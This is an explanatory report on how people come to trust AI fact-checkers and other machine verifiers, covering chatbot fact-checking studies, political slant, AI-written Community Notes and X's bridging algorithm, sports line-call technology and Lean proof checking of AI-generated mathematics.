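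Good evidence can help AI fact-checkers a great deal. A team from Stanford and other institutions had 15 models predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models did poorly alone but better with selected evidence. The politically slanted chatbots that He and colleagues built could search the live web and were told to consult sites such as Snopes where possible. They labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. But many of the headlines came from fact-checking sites, so the chatbots could often find a published answer.

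Chatbots' mistakes matter because people believe them. In the same experiments, trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot confirmed it and fell by about one point when a chatbot wrongly called it false. Trust in false headlines rose by only 0.27 to 0.45 points when a chatbot endorsed them. O'Neill's test of well-placed trust was whether people can tell which verdicts deserve acceptance, and participants did not do so reliably.

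### Accusations of bias

Critics can make a fact-checker less persuasive without showing that any of its verdicts are wrong. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party cut its persuasiveness by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. A shorter version, which mentioned only slanted training data and left out Sam Altman, OpenAI's unpopular chief executive, cut it by 23%, so most of the effect did not depend on mentioning him.

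A third group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that users should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This warning barely changed ChatGPT's persuasiveness. A company can apparently admit that its chatbot is fallible without making it much less persuasive, but the chatbot does lose persuasiveness when people hear that its errors favour their opponents.

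The researchers used only true statements about Altman and told each group the one likely to alienate it. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Critics on both sides could do the same with any large AI company that donates to both parties. The bias warning also made participants less willing to have an AI challenge their views again, so the effects could outlast the conversation.

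Musk and Trump have both described AI as biased towards the left. These statements are elite cues, and many Americans had reached a similar view from reading chatbots' answers. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers by 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. The participants did not know which model had written each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants, including many Democrats, rated nearly all the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answer, according to Stanford's business school.

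Hall wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that participants had judged Grok the most left-wing model, although the Polarization Research Lab had earlier reported that they gave OpenAI's models that rating. Yet Republicans on X were choosing Grok. The versions may have differed, but the contrast suggests that people choose a chatbot partly for what its name and owner represent, and not only for its answers.

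More recent models are also slanted. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 audit in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left's in 43%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but some of its answers were exclusively left-leaning.

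None of this shows that a chatbot's fact-checks are biased. Westwood and colleagues mostly asked about trade-offs between values, which facts alone cannot settle, and they cautioned that perceived slant is only one way to judge a model. A chatbot could favour higher taxes on the wealthy and still report inflation correctly. But readers may not separate a chatbot's political views from its factual accuracy. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was about political viewpoints in general, yet it weakened corrections on questions where academic economists largely agree.

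When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, but the models also became more ambivalent. That ambivalence is worth accepting on abortion or taxes, but not on a claim that is plainly false. In He and colleagues' experiments, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered average trust in false headlines, but it lowered trust in true ones in one experiment and raised it in the other. A checker that hedged to avoid accusations of bias would be much less useful.

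### Neutrality by government order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality", which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt or other documentation. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

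The disclosure rule could help both parties' supporters judge a model. The order's definition of neutrality is less likely to reassure them both, because its only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with Democrats. A Democrat has grounds to suspect that "neutral" here means acceptable to the administration. (A Republican could make the same complaint about an order that named only conservative ideas.)

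In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance on how agencies should comply, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave them until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in new contracts and to set up ways for staff to report answers that break the rules. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Hickok objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate their own products and provides weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor's evaluation of its own product is unlikely to persuade people who already distrust the vendor.

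Political pressure may affect commercial products too. When Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, it advertised a political lean "comparable to Grok", according to an opinion article in The New Republic. The article treats this as a surrender to conservative critics. Meta could answer that it was correcting a slant that even Democrats perceive. Outsiders cannot easily tell a surrender from a correction, and each camp is likely to prefer the explanation that suits it.

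### When each camp chooses its own verifier

One possible response to people's distrust of the other side's checkers is to let them choose their own, as participants did in He and colleagues' second experiment. Their choices only partly followed their politics. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three-quarters of moderates. Among conservatives, 64% chose the right-leaning chatbot and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

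Letting people choose their chatbot did limited harm in that experiment. Liberals and conservatives began with similar trust in true headlines from reputable outlets. After using the chatbots they had chosen, conservatives trusted those headlines somewhat less than liberals did. This gap did not appear in the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots. The gap was small, probably because both chatbots were usually right and had instructions to consult the same fact-checking sites.

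Grok and Perplexity give Democrats and Republicans less common ground. Suppose a Democrat who relies on Perplexity and a Republican who relies on Grok are both 50% sure of a claim, and each thinks their own chatbot is right 80% of the time, whether claims are true or false. If Perplexity calls the claim true and Grok calls it false, the Democrat's belief rises to 80% and the Republican's falls to 20%. They are now 60 percentage points apart, and each has a verdict to cite. On X, one chatbot rated a claim true and the other rated it false on about one in seven of the posts that both rated.

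Separate verifiers could be better than one shared verifier when the two chatbots agree, because neither camp can blame the verdict on a checker its opponents picked. Grok and Perplexity agreed on just over half of the posts they both rated. But a user who asks only one chatbot doesn't learn whether the other agrees. Most requests to Grok were also replies in threads that other people had started, so the person who most needs to accept a verdict often didn't choose the verifier.

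A camp's own verifier should be most persuasive when it contradicts that camp, and some partisan chatbots do this. Trump's social network, Truth Social, launched an AI search tool that his allies billed as a "patriotic" alternative to biased chatbots, but the tool contradicted conspiracy theories he had long promoted. Perplexity supplied the technology, so the company behind the favourite checker of Democrats on X also powered one made for Trump's supporters. In Newstalk ZB's *Too woke for them*, the commentator Karpf argued that such answers show the limits of rewriting history, because people in power can't change what others said in past years.

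They can, however, change whether a chatbot repeats it. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a government website with a chatbot that bases its answers on official sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and from Grok. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found that the chatbot contradicted many of Trump's claims, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The chatbot said that Biden had won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232 and that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025. The next day, it told Dale that it could not answer questions about the election or several other subjects.

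Asked about the corrections, the White House said the site would continue to be updated with "the most accurate information". The chatbot still debunked some of Trump's other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). But an owner has the strongest motive to interfere with the verdicts that could persuade its own side. Letting each camp choose a verifier can help settle a dispute only if the verifier's owner doesn't interfere when verdicts go against the people who chose it.

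## AI-written Community Notes judged by raters who usually disagree

Rival camps could share a verifier whose verdicts both must approve, instead of each choosing its own. X tries this with Community Notes, the short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. Volunteers or AI systems write the notes, and other volunteers rate them. X then applies a *bridging rule*, which approves a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other endorse it. An AI-written note therefore needs human approval before it appears, whereas Grok's verdicts in replies to posts appear at once.

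### From a flagged post to a visible note

Users who doubt a post can ask for a note directly, and X also counts other signs of doubt, such as replies asking Grok whether the post is true. Human contributors may write a note about any post at any time, but AI writers, which X first admitted in September 2025, can write only about posts that users have flagged in one of these ways.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own engineers, describes the rules for AI writers. A new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. X checks these for broken links and abuse, and a model trained on past ratings estimates whether raters would find them helpful. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its score, which is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided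 by the total. A writer with a score of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a score of 20% can write 500.

Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can see from a label whether an AI wrote it. A note generally needs about ten ratings before X will show it and about five before X will reject it. Most notes never get a verdict. In October 2026, 88% were still in the category "needs more ratings", a share that had been fairly stable for three years (DiResta, 2026, in *Briefing*).

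### How the bridging rule works

X converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits a model that predicts them:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Leniency is how readily a rater approves notes in general. Raters who usually approve the same notes get similar viewpoint scores, and raters who usually disagree get scores with opposite signs. A note gets a positive score if raters with positive scores especially like it. The product of the rater's and note's scores raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. X infers these scores from ratings alone, but they line up closely with politics, with negative scores corresponding to the left and positive scores to the right (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

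Only the note-quality term counts towards showing a note. Counting leniency would help notes that happened to reach generous raters, and counting the viewpoint product would help notes that pleased one side. Note quality is the approval left after the model accounts for both. Despite its name, it measures agreement across viewpoints, not accuracy. X's technical guide has long given the main threshold as 0.40, and X applies further checks.

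Suppose, for example, that the overall mean is 0.30, all raters have a leniency of zero, and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| | Left raters who approve | Right raters who approve | Overall approval | Note viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 40 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 82% | −0.45 | 0.25 |

In this simple case, note quality is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the overall mean. For note B, that is (1.00 + 0.10) ÷ 2 − 0.30 = 0.25. X would show note A and withhold note B, even though B has higher overall approval. Another 400 approving raters on the left would not change B's score.

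The rule also gives each side something close to a veto. In this example, a note that every left rater approves still needs approval from 40% of right raters to reach 0.40. Some influencers have tried to use that power. CJR, a magazine about journalism, described how the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its 160,000 subscribers to downvote a note that raters had already approved. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. In the example, if four in ten right raters approved note A instead of eight, its quality would drop from 0.50 to 0.30 and it would disappear.

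The example leaves out that the model pulls a note's quality score towards zero when the note has few ratings, which matters for AI writers. A simplified version multiplies the score by n ÷ (n + 5), where n is the number of ratings and 5 is an invented penalty. A note with an unadjusted score of 0.50 would then get 0.33 after ten ratings and 0.45 after fifty. X would show it only after fifty, although raters liked it equally in both cases.

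### What raters thought of AI notes

Li and Bakker of MIT built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

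| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes: average share of "helpful" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 68% |
| Centre | 90% | 77% |
| Right | 73% | 67% |

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters. Raters at the centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. For a rater with viewpoint v, the published coefficients give:

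AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

The advantage peaks at about 0.11 among raters slightly left of centre. It falls to zero at about +0.55 on the right and −1.00 on the left, and beyond those points the formula implies that raters prefer human notes. Li and Bakker did not publish these crossing points, which are calculated here from the coefficients. They are only a rough guide, because a curve of this shape must bend downwards at both ends, whatever the most extreme raters think.

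A second version of the model, with raters sorted into three groups, gives a similar result. Its coefficients imply an AI advantage of about 0.095 on the left but only 0.012 on the right. Li and Bakker concluded that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. Their evidence is strong on the left and in the centre but much weaker on the right.

The sources cited in the notes may explain some of the difference. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% for human writers. Human writers more often cited posts on X, which appeared in 18.7% of their notes and 4.2% of the AI's. Raters who distrust the mainstream press therefore had more to object to in the AI's notes. Raters' knowledge that an AI had written the notes is a less likely explanation, since AI labels did no worse than fact-checkers' labels among the Republicans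 in Hegemann's experiment.

Unlike participants in most experiments, these raters were using X as they normally would, so they had little reason to guess what researchers wanted. But they were volunteers who had signed up to judge notes, and a "helpful" rating doesn't show that the rater, let alone the author of the post, changed their mind. Li and Bakker were also testing their own system, and both had earlier written a paper with members of X's Community Notes team. However, they published the system's code, and X's ratings are public, so others can check the result.

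### Why X showed fewer of the AI notes

Although raters liked the AI notes better, X showed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap mainly to timing. The AI had to wait for users to flag a post before writing a note. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, so the scoring model's penalty for having few ratings affected the AI notes more.

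To remove this disadvantage, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes now averaged a quality score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes, a statistically significant difference. With so few ratings per note, only 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have passed the threshold, and that difference was not statistically significant.

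Human notes had no clear lead in other checks. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human notes. That comparison is less convincing, since good notes may attract more ratings. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, the shares were also close, at 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes.

The AI's lead looks modest when the same person judges both notes. Raters gave the two notes the same score in 71% of such comparisons and scored the AI note higher in 54.4% of the rest. The AI had a clearer advantage in avoiding rejection, with raters rejecting 1.1% of AI notes and 4.1% of human notes on the same posts.

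### Wider counts of AI notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, looks at every AI writer on X rather than one. It covers 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, the reverse of Li and Bakker's result.

The choice of posts probably explains much of this conflict. R Street compared notes on different posts, and people write many notes about cryptocurrency scams and other spam that AI writers largely ignore. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, all of which users had flagged. Human notes on those posts were about twice as likely to appear as human notes overall in R Street's data (18.0% against 8.9%). Notes on flagged posts seem more likely to appear, whoever writes them.

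R Street's data on raters' reasons are more informative about the writing itself. Raters who marked a note unhelpful called it argumentative or biased in 21% of cases if an AI had written it and 33% if a person had. This fits the idea that machines can phrase corrections so that they offend fewer people. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note, at 51%, compared with 42% for human notes. In one note, an AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Such complaints resemble the belief, common in the label experiments, that machines lack human judgement.

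Purnell also calculated a "verdict success rate" of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This rate counts only notes that raters finally approved or rejected, so it leaves out notes that X held back because support came mainly from one side. Those are the failures that matter most when the public is divided, so the share of all notes that were shown is a better guide.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an earlier analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, reports that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, and that raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. Results varied widely between accounts, unsurprisingly, since each developer designs a different system.

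The Tow Center also found that a false AI-drafted note can reach the public even if raters never approve it, a weakness the bridging rule cannot fix. In October 2025 an AI drafted a note claiming that a new video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, so the rule worked as intended on X itself, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread with the Community Notes name attached. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

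### X becomes the main author

The share of visible notes written by AI soon rose from a small minority to about half. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, Purnell warned that a few operators, whose identities and models were mostly unknown, might introduce a consistent slant.

The biggest operator is X itself. Miller and colleagues disclosed that the company's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. DiResta reported that by September its six accounts wrote 55%. The system uses two versions of Grok, so most of the notes X shows are now drafted by a chatbot whose answers Musk has repeatedly had changed.

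X's defence is that writing a note does not give the writer power to publish it. The Community Writer faces the same quotas and bridging rule as every other AI writer, so a slanted note should fail unless it also appeals to raters on the other side. The Community Writer's code is public, and X has published the rating algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit them. X's engineers add that AI writing has increased the number of notes shown each day by 86%, and that 42% of posts with a visible note had only AI-written notes.

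DiResta accepts that raters remain a real filter, but argues that X has taken back much of the power it claimed to have given to users. About 9% of the notes by X's own AI writer are rated "helpful", roughly the same as for other leading AI writers, and its advantage comes from volume. In June it drafted about 240,000 notes, and about 3,600 of them became visible. X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders must pay for both.

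Both arguments are sound, because one concerns who approves notes and the other concerns who writes them. Raters can block X's notes, but they can only choose among notes that have been written, so a company that drafts most of the successful ones has a large say in which false claims get corrected at all.

The Community Writer also filters posts and notes by their chance of approval. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a visible note, and it discards 83% of posts from the largest feed of flagged posts. Another uses early ratings to assess each submitted note and can delete it after as few as three. These steps save volunteers' time, and the system uses only 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of visible notes. But they may also lead the system to avoid false claims on which the two sides will disagree.

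### The most divisive posts

The main criticism of Community Notes is that they are least likely to appear where people most need a shared verdict. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, ISD, December 2025) analysed notes from March 2024 to March 2025. The researchers reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 American elections that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but X had published only two. Posts left without notes included claims that Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election.

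The researchers also sampled 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which together had over 111 million views. Only 10% had a visible note, and the median delay was 46 hours. Of the rest, half had at least one proposed note that never gathered enough helpful ratings. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, just over 20% of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received a note. These samples are small and predate AI writers, and the researchers decided for themselves which notes deserved to appear.

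Notes were scarce around the 2024 election partly because of what people chose to write about. In the three days before the vote, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes became visible, according to Poynter (2024). But only around 13% of the notes written in that period concerned the election, so political deadlock cannot explain the whole figure. Meta, which copied X's system for Facebook and Instagram, had a similar rate. According to a comment submitted to the company's Oversight Board (2025), 6% of Meta's notes had been published by September 2025.

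Notes can fail for two reasons, which need different remedies. Some have too few ratings, and X could help by recruiting volunteers or directing their attention better. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings they needed. Others have plenty of support, but mainly from one side. Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes in R Street's data, Purnell classed 7,040 as only short of ratings. By that count, X held back the other 15,500 or so because raters split along ideological lines.

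AI writing has not removed this obstacle. In 2026 a right-wing influencer presented changes in the Associated Press's running vote totals for the Los Angeles mayoral election as signs of fraud, and Musk amplified the allegations. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement all disputed them. DiResta, who has supported Community Notes since 2022 and runs an AI writer on it, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed.

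Defenders reply that AI writers are reducing the problem. R Street found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects, compared with 5.7% of human ones. For war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Part of the difference probably comes from which posts AI writers choose, as it does overall, and the study sorted notes into subjects by keyword. Even so, less argumentative wording could plausibly persuade some raters on the other side, though X still did not show about five in six AI notes on political subjects.

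They can also point to the accuracy of the notes that do appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals judged 98% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. By O'Neill's standard, that is a good reason to trust a visible note, but it doesn't help someone reading a false post that has no note.

A stronger defence is that X must withhold some notes to keep the visible ones credible to both sides. Under majority voting, X would publish note B from the example above, and raters on the right would have good reason to think their opponents controlled the system. But withholding a note is not neutral either, because the false post keeps spreading. Full Fact (2025) complained that X had no framework for weighing the harm a claim might do and covered the most harmful content poorly. The bridging rule requires as much agreement to correct a dangerous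 rumour during a hurricane as it does for celebrity gossip.

Delay also limits how much notes can help. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But ISD measured a median wait of 15.6 hours between a misleading post and its note, and most people see a post within a few hours of publication.

### Trust in notes compared with expert labels

People seem to trust notes more than the short warnings that platforms used to attach on the advice of professional fact-checkers. In a 2024 experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite, people trusted notes that explained what was wrong with a post more than generic misinformation flags. The pattern held across the political spectrum, and the added context was the main reason people trusted the notes more, according to de la Fuente and colleagues.

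People may have trusted notes more than generic flags because notes include reasons and sources, so this result doesn't establish that people trust crowds more than experts, as is often claimed. A fairer test would compare a note with an equally detailed explanation signed by an expert. The result does suggest that professional fact-checkers could recover some trust by showing their reasons on the post itself. It doesn't show how much the bridging rule adds.

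ISD's researchers also found from users' posts that even some people whom notes had corrected supported the programme. They suspected that this support depends partly on notes rarely addressing the most controversial claims. If so, lowering X's threshold to correct more election rumours could reduce the trust that makes a correction persuasive.

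## Sports calls and computer-checked proofs

X shows a note only after raters from both sides approve it. Tennis players and mathematicians regularly accept a machine's ruling without such a vote, even when it goes against them. Players usually have to trust the ruling, whereas mathematicians can rerun the check on their own computers.

### Line calls, strike zones and video referees

Professional tennis has used a camera system called Hawk-Eye to rule on disputed line calls since 2006. It reconstructs the ball's path from several camera views and calculates where the ball touched the ground. At first, players could challenge a limited number of calls by human line judges, and Hawk-Eye's ruling was final. The psychologist George Mather found in *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008) that about 39% of 1,473 challenges succeeded. Many tournaments have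 since replaced line judges altogether. Wimbledon did so in 2025, and its players can no longer challenge line calls.

Major League Baseball kept its human umpires when it adopted an automated ball-strike system for the 2026 regular season. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately appeal to the cameras, which locate the ball to within a fraction of an inch. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. The league also had to define the strike zone precisely enough for a computer, so it now runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. In a 2025 spring training trial, teams won 617 of 1,182 challenges, or 52%, according to the Associated Press.

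In football, the video assistant referee (VAR) is a person who watches replays and advises the referee on incidents such as goals, penalties and red cards. Spitz and colleagues (2021) studied 9,732 VAR checks in 2,195 matches. Experts judged that referees' initial decisions were right 92.1% of the time and their final decisions 98.3% of the time. On balance, VAR therefore corrected about one checked decision in sixteen.

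Even offside calls, which are mostly a matter of measurement, can be wrong. When a camera records 50 frames a second, a player sprinting at 8 metres a second moves 16 centimetres between frames. If the pass happens between two frames, an official who draws lines on either one may misjudge a close offside. Newer systems reduce this error with more and faster cameras.

### What Hawk-Eye's pictures leave out

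After a close call, Hawk-Eye shows an animation in which the ball leaves a sharp mark on or beside the line. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected that viewers can easily mistake this reconstruction for a record of what happened. Hawk-Eye's makers gave its average error as 3.6 millimetres, but the animation showed no margin of error. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye ruled that a shot by Rafael Nadal was in by about one millimetre. His opponent, Roger Federer, was sure it was out and asked the umpire to turn the system off.

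To estimate roughly what the graphic left out, suppose Hawk-Eye's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.6 millimetres, and balls near the line are equally likely to land on either side.

| Distance by which Hawk-Eye shows the ball in | Chance that the ball was really out |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | about 41% |
| 3 mm | about 25% |
| 5 mm | about 13% |
| 10 mm | about 1% |

On these assumptions, Federer's objection was nearly as likely to be right as wrong. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to display the uncertainty. Cricket's rules allow for some of it. When ball tracking predicts that the ball would only have clipped the stumps, the umpire's original decision stands.

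The graphics also can't show anyone that the system is off. At Wimbledon in July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Britain's Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball clearly long. The system made no call because an operator had mistakenly turned off tracking on part of the court. The umpire had the point replayed, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she went on to win the match. She complained that officials had stolen the game from her and suggested they could say what they liked because her opponent was local. The club apologised, found that the system had missed three calls, and removed the operators' ability to manually switch off tracking.

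Pavlyuchenkova suspected the people in charge, not the cameras. Even an impartial machine can have an operator whom one side distrusts, as Grok does. Football had a similar failure in 2023, when the footage clearly showed that a Liverpool goal against Tottenham had been wrongly disallowed, but the video assistant referee misunderstood the referee's original decision and let it stand.

### Why players accept the rulings

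Accuracy alone has not made VAR popular. In a YouGov poll in early 2020, about two-thirds of British fans who watched the Premier League said it had made matches less enjoyable. But only about one in seven wanted to abolish it, and most wanted to keep it with changes. The league's clubs voted 19 to 1 in 2024 to keep it. Fans and clubs apparently valued more accurate decisions but disliked the delays and the arguments that remained.

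A rule agreed before play helps people accept a call if it leaves little to interpret. Tennis players agree in advance that a ball touching the line is in, so they can dispute only where it landed. Football's rules are also fixed before the match, but a referee must still judge whether a tackle was reckless, and a video assistant referee must judge whether the referee made a "clear and obvious" error. Replays can make people more certain of what happened without helping them agree on how to punish it. Even a precise rule isn't always enough, since fans also complain about goals disallowed because a toe was offside.

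The right to challenge seems to help too. Major League Baseball surveyed fans and team staff after testing different systems in the minor leagues:

| Preferred system | Fans | Team staff |
|---|---|---|
| Human umpire, with challenges to the machine | 47% | 61% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 30% | 11% |
| Human umpire only | 23% | 28% |

This resembles the job seekers' preference for AI hiring systems that involve a human in the decision, although in baseball the machine's call is final. Fans may also enjoy the drama of a challenge. But challenges can't be essential to acceptance, because tennis has largely dropped them and its players still comply with the calls.

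Low stakes don't explain the differences between sports well. A Wimbledon title is worth millions, and fans care about football at least as much as tennis. Stakes may help explain why sport is easier than politics, since a losing player can soon enter another tournament and the score doesn't affect anyone's taxes.

Hawk-Eye has another advantage over most political fact-checkers. A random error of a few millimetres is as likely to help one player as the other, so neither has reason to expect more wrongful rejections than their opponent. In the belief formula, T is the same for both sides. This equality may matter more than the size of the error, though comparing three sports that differ in many ways can't prove it.

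Sport is also weaker evidence of trust than it looks. Jack Draper, then Britain's leading male player, doubted at Wimbledon in 2025 that the line calls were completely accurate, but he had to play on or forfeit. O'Neill discounted such forced choices as evidence of trust. Sport mainly shows that people will comply with a ruling they disbelieve if both sides agreed to accept such rulings and the game can't continue without one.

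### How a sceptic can rerun a proof

Nobody can repeat a ball's bounce, but anyone with a suitable computer can recheck a proof written for a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Leonardo de Moura introduced the most popular one, Lean, in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

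Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A small program called the *kernel* does the checking, so no one needs to trust the proof's source (Subramanian 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). An AI may produce a proof by guesswork or by copying a rival, but the kernel will reject it if a step doesn't follow.

Lean's manual also describes how to check a proof from someone who may be cheating. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category and recommends a tool called Comparator:

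1. The sceptic writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank.
2. The other party submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps malicious code from tampering with the check.
4. It confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, and that the proof assumes only permitted axioms.
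5. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels check the proof.

Using several kernels guards against a bug in any one of them, and Lean has had such a bug. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one flawed proof in a thousand, and their bugs were unrelated, both would accept only about one flawed proof in a million. But extra kernels don't help if the sceptic has written down the wrong theorem, because they will all check that same theorem.

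Under this arrangement, rivals don't have to agree on whether the author is honest, or even on which kernel to trust, since each can use their own. No fact-checker in the earlier experiments could offer that.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased AI model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

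About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Lean's kernel would reject an argument that relied on a wrong sign, so the withdrawals illustrate what Lean is good for, but three papers are too few to show how much safer the checked manuscripts are.

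Code that accompanies a paper may also prove less than the paper does. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title could think it proved the conjecture.

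The same gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One "exotic" sphere, with the same basic shape as the standard four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, is enough to refute the conjecture. Lean accepted the proof that one exists. The papers' broader claim is that infinitely many exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

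People can accept that a theorem is true and still think a company should not be the one to announce it. Some mathematicians had objections to the October release that checking the proofs could not settle. A group whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

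### Whether the theorem says what people think it says

A small slip can change what a formal statement means. Xena gives the example of a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. The attempt lets a, b and c be any of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the attempted statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

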